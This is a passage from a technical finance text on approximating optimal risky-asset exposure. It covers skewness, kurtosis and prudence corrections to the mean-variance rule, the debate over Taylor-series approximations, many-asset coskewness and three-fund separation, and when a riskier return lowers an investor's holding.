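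The example is still useful because it shows that a risk can be "small" in a sense that doesn't satisfy Pratt's condition. Shrinking every outcome of a gamble in proportion satisfies the condition, but making a disaster less likely without making it less severe does not.

### Shorter periods

Frequent trading does not necessarily make skewness and kurtosis irrelevant. The corrections in the expansion disappear as S goes to zero because the derivation holds s and κ fixed. Shortening the investment period lowers S, but it may also raise s and κ.

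Suppose that excess returns over separate intervals of equal length are independent and have the same distribution. Over a fraction τ of a year, the mean and variance are τ times their annual values. So are the third central moment and the excess of the fourth central moment over 3σ⁴, its value for a normal distribution. The ratios therefore change as follows:

- the Sharpe ratio becomes S√τ
- skewness becomes s/√τ
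- excess kurtosis, κ − 3, becomes (κ − 3)/τ

In the second-order correction, ½psS, the two square roots cancel. They also cancel in ½p²s²S², and τ cancels in the part of the temperance term that comes from excess kurtosis. The rest of the S² correction shrinks in proportion to τ. As the period becomes very short, the exposure approaches

m/(Aσ²) · {1 + ½psS + [½p²s² − (1/6)pt(κ − 3)]S² + …},

where every moment is an annual one.

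A hypothetical asset has a mean annual return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%. Its price halves without warning once every 25 years on average. These crashes account for a quarter of the variance, and small continuous movements account for the rest.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | ½psS for γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.300 | −0.6 | 1.6 | −12.5% |
| Month | 0.087 | −2.2 | 18.8 | −12.5% |
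| Trading day | 0.019 | −9.9 | 394 | −12.5% |

The usual rule gives 0.50 for every period. The exact exposure in the limit of continuous trading solves

0.08 − 0.09α − 0.02(1 − 0.5α)^(−3) = 0.

Here 0.08 is the asset's average growth while no crash occurs, and 0.09α is the deduction for the risk of the continuous movements. The last term is the annual crash rate, 0.04, times the loss per dollar, 0.5, times marginal utility after a crash. The solution is α = 0.430, and the expansion gives 0.427. Trading more often doesn't move α towards 0.50, because the investor can't sell while the price is jumping.

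If prices move continuously and their increments are independent, those increments are normally distributed, so s and κ − 3 are zero and the remaining corrections vanish as τ goes to zero. This leaves the usual rule, which Merton (1971) derived for prices driven by Brownian motion, a continuous random movement. The risky share can exceed 1 without risking ruin, because an investor who has borrowed can reduce her holding as the price falls.

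Pratt's formula can work even when the total return over a long horizon isn't normal. In one of Ewald's examples, the payoff is skewed because it depends on both a Brownian motion and its square. As the horizon τ shortens, the skewness of the news about this payoff shrinks in proportion to √τ, whereas crashes make skewness grow as 1/√τ. Ewald proves that the formula becomes accurate for a broad class of payoffs driven by Brownian motion, and leaves jumps to future work.

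Samuelson (1970), in *The Fundamental Approximation Theorem of Portfolio Analysis in terms of Means, Variances*, defends mean-variance analysis for small risks. His scaling, described earlier, shrinks the return without changing its shape, so skewness stays fixed and its effect vanishes as the risk shrinks. Applied to short periods, the theorem justifies mean-variance analysis for an investor who trades often in a market without jumps. It doesn't cover the crash asset, whose daily return has a different shape from its annual return. Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, requires the portfolio's higher moments to be moderate relative to its second moment, a condition that crashes can violate over any period.

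Data on actual portfolios give Samuelson some support. *On the Use of Mean-Variance and Quadratic Approximations in Implementing Dynamic Investment Strategies* compares approximate portfolios with exact ones for power utility. It finds that mean-variance portfolios are very close to the exact ones when investors revise them every quarter, but often sharply different when they revise them once a year. We would expect this if the corrections that shrink as the period shortens are large, but it doesn't rule out a smaller correction for jumps that remains at every frequency.

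### The dispute over Taylor approximations

Economists have argued since the 1970s about a closely related shortcut, which approximates expected utility by expanding utility around mean wealth and keeping only two, three or four moments. In *The Erroneous Approximation of Expected Utility by Means of a Taylor Series Expansion* (1976), Otto Loistl concluded that the mean-variance version is a poor approximation and that adding higher moments makes it worse.

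The expansion can fail when wealth is lognormal, one of the cases Loistl studied. The table gives the expected logarithm of wealth relative to its mean.

| Standard deviation of log wealth | Exact | Two moments | Three moments | Four moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.0200 | −0.0204 | −0.0187 | −0.0202 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.86 | +3.78 | −80.3 |

All three approximations are tolerable at a standard deviation of 0.2, which is typical of one year in the stock market, although the three-moment approximation is the worst. At a standard deviation of 1, which corresponds to holding stocks for 25 years at the same volatility, the two-moment approximation is still roughly right, but adding more moments makes the results meaningless.

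Hassett, Sears and Trennepohl (1982), in *Asset Preference and the Measurement of Expected Utility*, replied that Loistl's returns lay outside the region where the series converges. For log utility, the expansion around mean wealth converges only for outcomes between zero and twice the mean, and lognormal wealth always has some probability of exceeding twice the mean. They argued that adding terms does improve the approximation within the region, and they gave examples in which an approximation using only two moments is nearly exact.

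They were just as worried about people who use three moments carelessly. In one example, each of five securities returns $5.20 per dollar with probability 0.2 and 20 cents otherwise, and exactly one of them returns the higher amount each year. An equal holding of all five therefore returns $1.20 for certain. An investor with log utility would value a dollar invested in a single security the same as a certain 38 cents. The three-moment approximation puts that value at about $3.03, so an investor who relied on it would put everything into one security. The two-moment approximation is also inaccurate, but it correctly ranks the equal holding higher.

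Another example from Hassett and colleagues overstates how badly the expansion can fail. An asset returns 300% with probability ⅓ and 0% otherwise, and the log investor's true risk premium is 0.41 of her initial wealth. They apply a three-moment formula by Alex Kane and get −2. Much of this error comes from measuring risk aversion at initial wealth rather than mean wealth, and from using the third moment around zero rather than around the mean. Correcting both gives 0.33.

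Even when the series converges, adding a moment can make the approximation worse, as Jondeau and Rockinger (2006) point out. In the skewed gamble from the section on prudence, a log investor with $100 could lose $80, win $100 or break even. The series converges for all three outcomes, and the true risk premium is $6.38. The estimate is $4.40 with two moments, $3.82 with three and $5.63 with four. The third moment lowers the estimate because skewness is positive, and only the fourth begins to account for the long tails.

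Hlawitschka (1994), in *The Empirical Nature of Taylor-Series Approximations to Expected Utility*, distinguished whether the infinite series converges from whether its first few terms rank portfolios well, two questions that Loistl and his critics had conflated. The second question is empirical, and its answer doesn't depend on convergence. The first few terms of a divergent series can give an excellent approximation, as the first row of the lognormal table shows.

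An investor choosing a portfolio needs the approximation to pick nearly the right holdings. Garlappi and Skoulakis (2011), in *Taylor series approximations to expected utility and optimal portfolio choice*, gave conditions under which the approximate expected utility of a given portfolio converges to the exact value, and conditions on returns under which the chosen portfolio converges as well. For skewed returns, they recommend first applying a transformation that makes the distribution more symmetric and narrows its range.

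*On the quality of Taylor approximations to expected utility* (Skoulakis, 2012) compares expansions in the gross return and in its logarithm for a CRRA investor and returns with skewness and excess kurtosis. The logarithm has a mathematical advantage because power utility of wealth is an exponential function of log wealth, and the series for an exponential converges everywhere. *Expected utility approximation and portfolio optimisation* (Fahrenwaldt and Sun, 2020) proves that when wealth itself is the variable, a higher-order polynomial doesn't necessarily approximate expected utility better, even in Merton's model with continuous prices.

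Defenders of mean-variance analysis rely mainly on how well it performs in practice. *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* used historical security returns to compare portfolios that maximize expected log utility with mean-variance portfolios. The approximations were very good in every case, and many of the portfolios were virtually identical. *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, a review of half a century of such research, argues that critics mistake sufficient conditions for necessary ones. Normal returns or quadratic utility would make the method exact, but an investor needs only a portfolio on the mean-variance frontier that comes close to maximizing her expected utility. The crash asset with a Sharpe ratio of 1/3 doesn't refute this. The frontier built from that asset and the safe one includes every positive exposure, including the exact solution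 of 0.414, but the usual rule chooses the wrong point on it.

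## Several risky assets, and the size of the corrections in US data

When there are several risky assets, prudence changes the mix an investor buys. Under the usual rule, everyone with the same beliefs buys the same mix, and risk aversion determines only how much of it they buy.

### The expansion with many assets

Let x now be a vector, a list of the assets' excess returns, with means m and covariance matrix Σ, and let y = x − m be the surprises. The exposure α is a vector too. Final wealth is w + α'x, where α'x is the sum of each exposure times its return. (After a vector, the prime marks a sum of this kind. After u it still marks a derivative.) Each asset has its own first-order condition:

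E[x u'(w + α'x)] = 0.

Expanding marginal utility around safe wealth, as with one asset, gives

m − A·E[xx']α + ½AP·E[x(α'x)²] − … = 0.

Again the means are of order k, and α = α₁ + α₂ + …, with α₁ of order k and α₂ of order k². The terms of order k give Σα₁ = m/A, and those of order k² give Σα₂ = ½P·E[y(α₁'y)²]. Therefore

α = Σ⁻¹m/A + (P/(2A²))·Σ⁻¹E[y(m'Σ⁻¹y)²] + …

The first piece is the usual rule for many assets. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ adjusts each asset's mean for its variance and its covariance with the other assets. Any positive multiple of Σ⁻¹m has the highest available Sharpe ratio, which we now call S, with S² = m'Σ⁻¹m. Finance textbooks call this mix the tangency portfolio.

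The second piece depends on coskewness. Let q = m'Σ⁻¹y be the surprise in the tangency portfolio's return. Then E[yq²] is the vector of covariances between each asset's return and q². An asset has positive coskewness if it tends to do well when the portfolio moves a long way, up or down. Its own skewness matters only through its effect on the skewness of the whole portfolio. Multiplying the vector by Σ⁻¹ gives the coefficients from a regression of q² on the assets' returns, which are the holdings whose return tracks q² most closely.

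### An asset that pays when the market moves

Suppose a stock has the long-tailed return from the introduction, which is +55% or −45% with probability ⅛ each and +5% otherwise. A second asset gains 30% whenever the stock makes a large move and loses 10% otherwise. It resembles a straddle, a pair of options that pays off when a price moves far in either direction. Its mean excess return is zero and it is uncorrelated with the stock, so the usual rule gives 0.80 for the stock and zero for the straddle.

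The straddle's coskewness is positive, however. With q = 0.8y for the stock, q² is 0.16 after a large move and zero otherwise, so the covariance of q² with the straddle is ¼ × 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.012. Dividing by the straddle's variance, 0.03, gives 0.4. For an investor with A = 1, the second-order holding is p/2 × 0.4 = 0.2p.

| Investor | Prudence ratio p | Stock, second order | Straddle, second order | Stock, exact | Straddle, exact |
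|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 |
| CARA | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Log | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

The log investor buys the straddle because her marginal utility is convex. If she held 0.80 of the stock and no straddle, an extra dollar would be worth 1.56 to her after a crash and 0.69 after a boom, or 1.13 on average, compared with 0.96 when the stock barely moves. The straddle shifts money to the crash and boom states, where it is worth more on average. It also lets her hold more of the stock than her exact exposure of 0.75 without it.

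### Three funds instead of two

Since P/(2A²) is p/(2A), the expansion is

α = (1/A)·{Σ⁻¹m + (p/2)·Σ⁻¹E[yq²] + …}

The two portfolios in braces depend only on beliefs about returns, so to this order, all investors who share those beliefs can build their holdings from the same three funds: the safe asset, the tangency portfolio and a skewness portfolio. Risk aversion sets the overall scale, and the prudence ratio sets the amount of the skewness portfolio per unit of the tangency portfolio.

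HARA investors with the same γ hold exactly the same mix of risky assets, and showing this requires no expansion. Their marginal utility is proportional to (1 + Aα'x/γ)^(−γ), so the first-order conditions imply that Aα depends only on γ and the distribution of returns. Two CRRA investors with different γ generally hold different mixes.

Not everyone can buy the straddle, because somebody has to sell it. Chabi-Yo and colleagues showed that when prices adjust until supply equals demand, investors all hold the market portfolio. Those whose prudence ratio is above the average, weighted by 1/A, also buy the skewness portfolio, and those below the average short it. In the example, if half the investors are CARA and half are log, the average p is 1.5 and the straddle's expected excess return has to fall to about −0.9%. At that price the log investors hold about 0.1 each and the CARA investors sell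 the same amount, even though they are prudent too. Chabi-Yo, Leisen and Renault (2014) describe the third fund as the best hedge of the squared market return in the published version of the theorem, *Aggregation of preferences for skewed asset returns*.

Alan Kraus and Robert Litzenberger built coskewness into a model of asset prices in 1976. In the standard model, an asset's expected return depends on its covariance with the market return. They added its covariance with the squared market return. Prudent investors accept a lower expected return on an asset when this second covariance is higher.

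The evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. Harvey and Siddique's *Conditional Skewness in Asset Pricing Tests* (2000) estimated that US stocks with low coskewness earned 3.60% a year more than those with high coskewness between 1963 and 1993. *Asset Pricing with Systematic Skewness*, by Anghel, Caraiani and colleagues, repeated the estimate with a fuller database and got 2.58%, which was not statistically significant. Its estimates for 1926 to 1963 (−3.15%) and 1994 to 2019 (+1.64%) were not significant either.

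Harvey and Siddique, in *Conditional Skewness in Asset Pricing*, replied with an estimate of 2.0% for 1994 to 2019. They also showed that their original figure could have been from 2.1% to 3.9%, depending on choices such as how to weight the stocks and how many months of data to use. They didn't address the earlier decades, when the premium had the wrong sign. Past coskewness is a noisy predictor of future coskewness, and Anghel and colleagues found stronger evidence of a premium when they predicted future coskewness from several characteristics of each stock.

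### Whelan's factor for many assets

The correction that Whelan proposed in July 2026, dividing the usual rule by 1 + S², carries over to many assets. Dropping everything after the second derivative leaves A·E[xx']α = m, where E[xx'] equals Σ + mm'. To solve the equation, try a multiple of the tangency portfolio, α = cΣ⁻¹m:

(Σ + mm')·cΣ⁻¹m = c(m + mS²) = c(1 + S²)m.

So c is 1/(A(1 + S²)). The investor still holds the tangency portfolio, but less of it than under the usual rule.

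As with one asset, the factor is exact for quadratic utility but otherwise captures only one of four terms of the same order. Carrying the many-asset expansion one step further gives

α₃ = (1/A)·{[(3/2)p − 1]S²·Σ⁻¹m + ½p²·Σ⁻¹E[yqv] − (1/6)pt·Σ⁻¹E[yq³]},

where v is the surprise in the return on the skewness portfolio. Whelan's factor supplies only the −1. If the returns have the moments of a joint normal distribution, the skewness portfolio is empty and E[yq³] is 3S²m. For a CRRA investor with γ above 1, the prudence and temperance terms then offset part of the −1, leaving −S²/γ² times the usual holding, as with one asset. For γ = 3, that is a ninth of the reduction that Whelan's factor makes.

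### Do holdings fall when the Sharpe ratio passes one?

Whelan concludes from the factor that once the Sharpe ratio exceeds 1, any investor should buy less as the mean rises further, as the quadratic investor does. Whelan adds that this rarely matters because real portfolios typically have Sharpe ratios below 1.

The conclusion is wrong for most utility functions in common use. Whelan's appendix contains a counterexample: a CARA investor facing normal returns has an exact exposure of m/(aσ²), which grows without limit as the mean rises.

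A short proof covers every investor whose absolute risk aversion is constant or falls with wealth. Let m rise while the surprises stay the same. The left side of the first-order condition then changes at the rate

E u'(W) + αE[x u''(W)], with W = w + αx.

The first part is positive. Since u'' = −A(W)u', the second part is −αE[A(W)·x·u'(W)]. When the exposure is positive, risk aversion is no higher than A(w) after a gain and no lower after a loss, so A(W)x is never more than A(w)x. E[A(W)·x·u'(W)] is therefore at most A(w)E[x u'(W)], which is zero by the first-order condition. So the second part can't be negative, and a higher mean always raises the exposure. Whelan's reversal requires risk aversion that increases with wealth, as it does under quadratic utility.

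The table takes Whelan's example, with γ = 3 and a standard deviation of 20%, and gives the return the long-tailed shape used above.

| Sharpe ratio | Usual rule | Whelan's formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 0.77 | 2.98 |

Whelan anticipates the objection that the reversal might come from wealth getting close to the peak of the quadratic utility function, beyond which more wealth lowers utility. He replies that at a Sharpe ratio (S) of 1, average wealth is only halfway from safe wealth to the peak. But wealth varies around its average, and under his formula the peak is always 1/S standard deviations above the average. At S = 1, normally distributed returns would put wealth past the peak about 16% of the time.

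### A century of US returns

Whelan tested his formula on inflation-adjusted monthly returns for the 1,196 months from July 1926 to February 2026. He used two data sets, one from Robert Shiller covering US stocks and long-term government bonds, and one from Kenneth French covering ten industry portfolios. The highest squared Sharpe ratio is about 0.028 a month in the first and 0.033 in the second, so the factor 1/(1 + S²) lowers every holding by about 3%.

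He then assumed CRRA utility, took the historical moments as the investor's beliefs, and compared this second-order portfolio with a fourth-order one. To find the fourth-order portfolio, he kept the terms with prudence and temperance and solved the longer first-order conditions, exactly for two assets and by numerical search for ten. In the table, the scale ratio is the size of the fourth-order portfolio divided by that of the second-order one. Cosine similarity measures how close their asset proportions are and equals 1 when they are identical.

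| γ | Stocks and bonds: scale ratio | Stocks and bonds: cosine similarity | Ten industries: scale ratio | Ten industries: cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 0.944 | 0.9968 | 0.912 | 0.9974 |
| 2 | 0.991 | 0.9988 | 0.957 | 0.9989 |
| 3 | 1.006 | 0.9993 | 0.971 | 0.9990 |
| 5 | 1.016 | 0.9996 | 0.982 | 0.9990 |

The mixes are close, but they can differ noticeably even when their cosine similarity is near 1. For the log investor, for example, stocks fall from 40% to 36% of the risky portfolio.

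These ratios are relative to a portfolio that Whelan has already scaled down. Compared with the usual rule, the fourth-order holdings of stocks and bonds are about 8% lower for log utility and 1% lower for γ = 5, and those of the industries are 12% and 5% lower. With normally distributed returns, the reduction would be only about 3% for log utility and 0.1% for γ = 5, so most of the reduction comes from coskewness and fat tails. Whelan's factor gets closer than the usual rule in seven of the eight cases, but partly by luck, because it makes a reduction of about the right size for a different reason.

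Whelan also computed the best possible CRRA portfolio from the full history of returns and measured how much of its advantage the second-order portfolio captures. The advantage is the gain in expected utility over a portfolio with the same total risky exposure, split equally among the assets. For stocks and bonds, the second-order portfolio misses 0.58% of this gain when γ is 2, 0.22% when γ is 3 and 1.45% when γ is 5. For the industries, it misses 2.46%, 1.28% and 0.87% at the same values of γ. These losses are tiny in dollars. For example, an investor with γ = 3 and $100,000 in stocks, bonds and cash would lose about six cents a month.

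Whelan's headline claim that the formula captures at least 95% of the gain is based on the 4.86% shortfall he reports for the log investor in stocks and bonds. The expected utilities printed beside that figure imply a shortfall of about 9%, which is still only about $26 a month on $100,000 for an investor whose risky holdings are eight times her wealth. The best portfolio has fewer stocks than the formula recommends. Fat tails are a likelier explanation for this than the positive skewness of stock returns, which Whelan cites, because positive skewness would lead a prudent investor to hold more stocks.

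With log utility and the ten industries, the formula gives a total risky position of more than four times wealth. In at least one month since 1926, that portfolio would have lost more than the investor's entire wealth. Log utility is undefined there, so Whelan leaves the case out of his comparison. The fourth-order portfolio stays solvent in every month, but the fourth-order approximation to true utility is much less accurate than it is for higher γ. Jondeau and Rockinger note that the Taylor series for power utility converges only within a limited range of wealth. For an expansion around safe wealth, the lower limit of that range is a loss of 100%.

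The monthly holding period also makes the formula look more accurate than it would over longer periods. If monthly returns are independent, S² for a full year is about twelve times as large, or 0.34 for stocks and bonds. Under Whelan's formula, an investor who revised her portfolio once a year would cut her holding by 25%, but the correct reduction is about 4% if γ = 3 and annual returns are roughly normal.

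### How far can one trust a local expansion?

We can use standard mathematics to partly answer Whelan's objection that Gollier's method has no error bound. Judd (1996), in *Approximation, Perturbation, and Projection Methods in Economic Analysis*, combines the implicit function theorem with Taylor's theorem. Together they imply that if we stop the expansion at the kⁿ term, the error is of order kⁿ⁺¹. This gives the rate at which the error shrinks as the mean approaches zero, but not its size for a given asset.

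Whelan's derivation also lacks an error bound. He truncates the expansion of the utility function, whereas Gollier truncates the expansion of the exposure. His evidence for the result's accuracy is the numerical comparisons above, which could also be run for Gollier's portfolio. Judd and Guu (2000), in *Bifurcation Methods for Asset Market Equilibrium Analysis*, made similar comparisons for their expansions of market equilibrium and found the expansions accurate even at realistic variances.

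Judd (2006), in *Perturbation Methods*, recommends checking an approximate solution by substituting it into the equation it should solve, and adding terms until the remainder is small enough. Take a CRRA investor with γ = 3 and an asset that returns +25% or −15% with equal probability. The usual rule gives an exposure of 0.417 and Whelan's formula gives 0.392. With marginal utility at safe wealth set to 1, substituting these exposures into the first-order condition leaves remainders of 0.0018 and 0.0045, respectively, instead of zero. Both are positive, so the investor should hold more than either formula gives. Dividing the smaller remainder by the steepness of the condition at that point, 0.107, gives an increase of 0.017. Adding this to 0.417 gives 0.434, which matches the exact solution to three decimals.

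The terms of the expansion can also go further if we combine them differently. Judd's 1996 chapter describes Padé approximation, which uses the same derivatives as a Taylor series to build a ratio of two polynomials, and reports that its error usually grows more slowly away from the starting point. Let a and b be the second-order and third-order corrections with one asset, as fractions of the usual exposure. The Taylor series multiplies that exposure by 1 + a + b. The simplest Padé version, for a return with some skewness, multiplies it by

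1 + a²/(a − b).

For the crash asset with a Sharpe ratio of 1/3, a is −0.593 and b is +0.480. The exact exposure is 0.414, and the Padé version gives 0.415, while the three-term series gives 0.548. The Padé version is less accurate for the jackpot asset that pays +59% or −1%, giving 1.29 when the exact exposure is 1.43, but it is still closer than the three-term series, which gives 0.94.

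## Does a riskier return always reduce the exposure?

Some risk-averse investors buy more of an asset when its return becomes riskier, as Rothschild and Stiglitz (1971) found in *Increasing risk II*. So the usual rule, under which an asset with the same mean and a larger variance always gets a smaller exposure, doesn't hold in general. Risk aversion, prudence and temperance determine which investors buy more, and we can find the exact conditions without assuming that anything is small.

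### A test for any change in the return

Suppose the investor holds a positive exposure α that is optimal for the current return distribution, so that E[x u'(w + αx)] = 0. Call the function inside the average

g(x) = x u'(w + αx).

Now let the distribution of x change while α, safe wealth and any other risks she bears stay the same. If the average of g falls below zero, expected utility now slopes downwards at α. Since expected utility is concave in the exposure, her new optimum is below the old one. If the average of g rises above zero, her new optimum is higher. The effect of a change therefore depends on the shape of g:

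- g' = u'(1 − αxA)
- g'' = αu''(2 − αxP)
- g''' = α²u'''(3 − αxT)

Here u', A, P and T are evaluated at final wealth, w + αx, not at safe wealth as in the expansion. The second line, for example, comes from differentiating u' + αxu'', which gives 2αu'' + α²xu''', and then replacing u''' with −Pu''.

Each derivative settles the effect of one kind of change.

- A first-order improvement moves probability from lower to higher returns, which raises the average of any increasing function. It raises the exposure if αxA is at most 1.
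- A mean-preserving spread lowers the average of any concave function. It lowers the exposure if αxP is at most 2.
- An increase in downside risk, which moves spread from high returns to low ones, lowers a prudent investor's exposure if αxT is at most 3.

Each condition must hold at every return in the range the change covers. For an investor who is risk averse, prudent and temperate, αxA, αxP and αxT are negative whenever x is negative, so only large gains can violate the conditions. She therefore always reduces her exposure if her possible losses become larger or more uncertain.

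The third condition explains, without an expansion, why the investor with γ = 3 held less of the crash asset than of the jackpot asset, which has less downside risk. She put 0.262 of her wealth in the jackpot asset, so even its 56% gain added only 15% to her wealth. At that level of wealth, αxT is about 0.6, far below 3.

### Where the benchmarks come from

A small spread replaces a return x with an even chance of x + h or x − h. It moves her wealth up or down by αh, so the harm is about ½α²h² times the size of u'' at w + αx. If she holds 1% more of the asset, α² grows by 2%, which increases the harm. But if x is a gain, she is also richer when the spread occurs, so the size of u'' shrinks by αxP percent, which reduces the harm.

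She can reduce the harm from a riskier return by holding less if αxP is below 2, and by holding more if it is above 2. The benchmark is 1 for a small improvement in the return, because the benefit is proportional to αu', and 3 for a small increase in downside risk, because the harm is proportional to α³u'''.

Menegatti and Peter (2022), in *Changes in Risky Benefits and in Risky Costs*, describe the two forces as a substitution effect, which leads the investor to replace risky wealth with safe wealth, and a precautionary effect, which can work in either direction. They show that the pattern continues, with a benchmark of n for a change that first affects the nth moment. Nakamura, in *The Effects of (m,n)th-Degree Stochastic Dominant Shifts*, gives the next case, a benchmark of 4 for an increase in "outer risk", which fattens the tails while preserving the first three moments. Changes that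 combine several kinds of harm need several conditions. For instance, if a return becomes riskier and its mean also falls, the benchmarks of 1 and 2 both apply.

### An investor who buys more of a riskier asset

Take a CRRA investor with γ = 3 and wealth of 1, and a safe return of zero. The risky asset returns +400% with probability 8/9 and −50% otherwise. Her first-order condition is

[(1 + 4α)/(1 − 0.5α)]³ = (8 × 4)/0.5 = 64.

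The cube root of 64 is 4, so 1 + 4α = 4 − 2α and α = 0.5. She ends up with 3 in the good outcome and 0.75 in the bad one.

Splitting the +400% outcome evenly into +200% and +600% leaves the mean unchanged and makes the asset riskier, but her optimal exposure rises to 0.528. She is still worse off, since her certainty equivalent falls from 1.84 to 1.73 even after she adjusts her holding.

To see why she buys more, suppose her exposure stays at 0.5. If the return is +200%, her wealth is 2 instead of 3, and another dollar is worth 3.4 times as much to her as it was at 3. An extra dollar of exposure pays half as much as it did at +400%, but the higher value of money more than makes up for that. At +600%, the extra exposure pays 1.5 times as much, and each dollar is worth 0.42 times as much. The average of the two products, ½ × 3.4 and 1.5 × 0.42, is 1.16, so an extra dollar of exposure is worth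 16% more to her in good times than before the split. The loss it adds in the bad outcome hasn't changed. In terms of the condition, αxP is 2 at +200% and 3 at +600%, so g is convex over the whole range of the spread.

The table shows how much expected utility the split costs her at different exposures, with marginal utility at safe wealth set to 1.

| Exposure | Loss from the split |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 |
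| 0.2 | 0.022 |
| 0.3 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 |
| 1.0 | 0.011 |

The loss peaks at an exposure just below 0.3, so an investor who starts above that level can reduce the loss by buying more, and one who starts below it by selling. If the chance of the +400% return is 2/7 instead of 8/9, the same investor starts with an exposure of 0.100, and splitting the gain lowers it to 0.090.

If returns have an upper limit, a spread always reduces the exposure when the exposure is small enough, because αxP goes to zero with α and eventually falls below 2 at every return. Jouini, Napp and Nocetti (2013), in *Economic Consequences of Nth-Degree Risk Increases and Nth-Degree Risk Attitudes*, recall Rothschild and Stiglitz's related conclusion that no risk-averse investor responds to every increase in risk by buying more of the risky asset.

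Even an improvement in the return can reduce the exposure. If the gain in the original asset rises from +400% to +500%, the investor with γ = 3 cuts her holding from 0.500 to 0.462. She is now so rich in the good outcome that she uses some of the improvement to protect herself in the bad one. The earlier proof that a higher mean raises her exposure doesn't apply here, because it covers the case where every return, including the one in the bad outcome, rises by the same amount.

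### What log and CRRA investors satisfy

For a CRRA investor, A, P and T at final wealth are γ, γ + 1 and γ + 2 divided by w + αx. The three conditions then simplify to

(γ − 1)αx ≤ nw, with n = 1, 2 or 3.

Investors with log utility or with γ below 1 satisfy all three conditions for any return. With the +400% asset, a log investor borrows to hold 1.750 times their wealth in it. Splitting the gain lowers this to 1.742, and increasing the gain to +500% raises it to 1.756.

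When γ is above 1, the conditions limit the gain the investor can make on her holding. The table gives the largest permitted gain, αx, as a percentage of safe wealth.

| Investor | Improvement | Mean-preserving spread | Downside risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRRA, γ ≤ 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| CRRA, γ = 3 | 50% | 100% | 150% |
| CRRA, γ = 10 | 11% | 22% | 33% |
| CARA, aw = 3 | 33% | 67% | 100% |

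These limits seldom matter for ordinary assets held for a year. With a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 25%, as in the introduction, the investor with γ = 3 holds about 0.27. A return would have to exceed +188% to violate the condition for an improvement, and +375% to violate the condition for a spread. None of the four return distributions in the introduction goes above +55%. Exceptions are more likely with lottery-like investments or when an investor fixes her holding for decades.

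### From the puzzle to the general rule

Economists found Rothschild and Stiglitz's result paradoxical, and for two decades they looked for restrictions on utility that would rule it out. In *Optimal Portfolios with One Safe and One Risky Asset*, Fishburn and Porter (1976) found that even a higher safe return can lead an investor to hold less of the safe asset. The higher safe return reduces every excess return, but it also makes her richer, so she may take more risk. This can't happen if her relative risk aversion never exceeds 1.

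Gollier and colleagues describe the result of this search as disappointing. A spread was sure to reduce the exposure if relative risk aversion was below 1 and rose with wealth W, and absolute risk aversion A fell with wealth. The prudence coefficient P makes this condition easier to understand. Since A' = A(A − P), relative risk aversion WA changes with wealth at the rate A(1 + WA − WP). If WA doesn't fall, relative prudence WP is at most 1 + WA, and therefore at most 2 when WA is at most 1.

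*The Effects of Shifts in a Return Distribution on Optimal Portfolios* (Hadar and Seo, 1990) gives necessary and sufficient restrictions for a portfolio of two risky assets. In the standard problem with a safe asset, the corresponding bounds are relative risk aversion of at most 1 for an improvement and relative prudence of at most 2 for a spread. In 2012, Chiu, Eeckhoudt and Rey extended the rule to changes of any order, which added relative temperance of at most 3 for downside risk.

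These bounds are stricter than the conditions on αxA, αxP and αxT. For prudence,

αxP = (w + αx)P − wP,

so αxP is relative prudence minus a term that is positive for a prudent investor with positive safe wealth. Relative prudence of at most 2 therefore guarantees the result, but the investor with γ = 3, whose relative prudence is 4, still cuts her exposure when αx is small. Jouini and colleagues prove that, in a class of problems that includes this one, the bounds are necessary if the result has to hold for all levels of wealth and all assets. When safe wealth is tiny compared with the gain, the subtracted term almost disappears.

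Chiu and his co-authors also interpreted the bounds using lotteries. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two gambles a person faces, one riskier than the other, and she must choose one gamble before the toss and double its stakes. If she is prudent and her relative prudence is at most 2, she doubles the stakes of the less risky gamble.

Menegatti and Peter warn against applying these results to insurance without adjustment, even though economists often treat choosing how much of a loss to insure as the portfolio problem in reverse. A mean-preserving spread in the size of the loss raises the demand for insurance under the same bound on prudence. But an increase in downside risk in the size of the loss moves spread from large losses to small ones. This benefits a prudent person, so she buys less insurance.

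### Changes that lower everyone's exposure

Other economists kept risk aversion as the only restriction on preferences and asked which changes in the return lower the exposure of every risk-averse investor. Rothschild and Stiglitz had offered an answer in 1971, but it was wrong. According to Christian Gollier and colleagues, the error was discovered after Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt relied on the 1971 answer in a paper that a journal had already accepted. Gollier found a counterexample to the paper's main result, and the three spent a month looking for the mistake before they traced it to Rothschild and Stiglitz's article.

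Gollier (1995), in *The Comparative Statics of Changes in Risk Revisited*, gave the correct condition. Let L(z) be the average of x when we count every return above z as zero. The change lowers the exposure of every risk-averse investor if and only if there is a number m such that

L_new(z) ≤ m·L_old(z) for every z.

This is sufficient because any decreasing marginal utility is a mixture of step functions that equal 1 up to some level of wealth and 0 beyond it. The average of g is therefore a sum of values of L with nonnegative weights. This average was zero under the old distribution, so it can't be positive under the new one.

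Rothschild and Stiglitz in effect required m to be 1. They required the average of g to fall for every concave utility function, including those of investors who would not have chosen α. Their condition fails even when every excess return doubles, although every investor then halves her exposure and is as well off as before. Gollier's condition holds in that case with m = 2.

Still, many simple spreads fail Gollier's test. Suppose the −50% return in the earlier example becomes −25% or −75% with equal probability. Every prudent investor then holds less. But an imprudent investor whose marginal utility drops sharply between the −50% and −25% outcomes may hold more, because she now has an even chance of avoiding the range where money is most valuable to her. We therefore have to assume prudence to conclude that this spread reduces the exposure.

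### Minimum holdings for prudent investors

The assumption of prudence also helps when an investor divides her wealth between two risky assets. Hadar and Seo (1988), in *Asset Proportions in Optimal Portfolios*, asked when every risk-averse investor will put at least a given fraction of her wealth in asset 1. The test uses a portfolio with exactly that fraction in asset 1. For every cut-off z, asset 1 must return at least as much on average as asset 2 in the outcomes where the portfolio's final value is at or below z.

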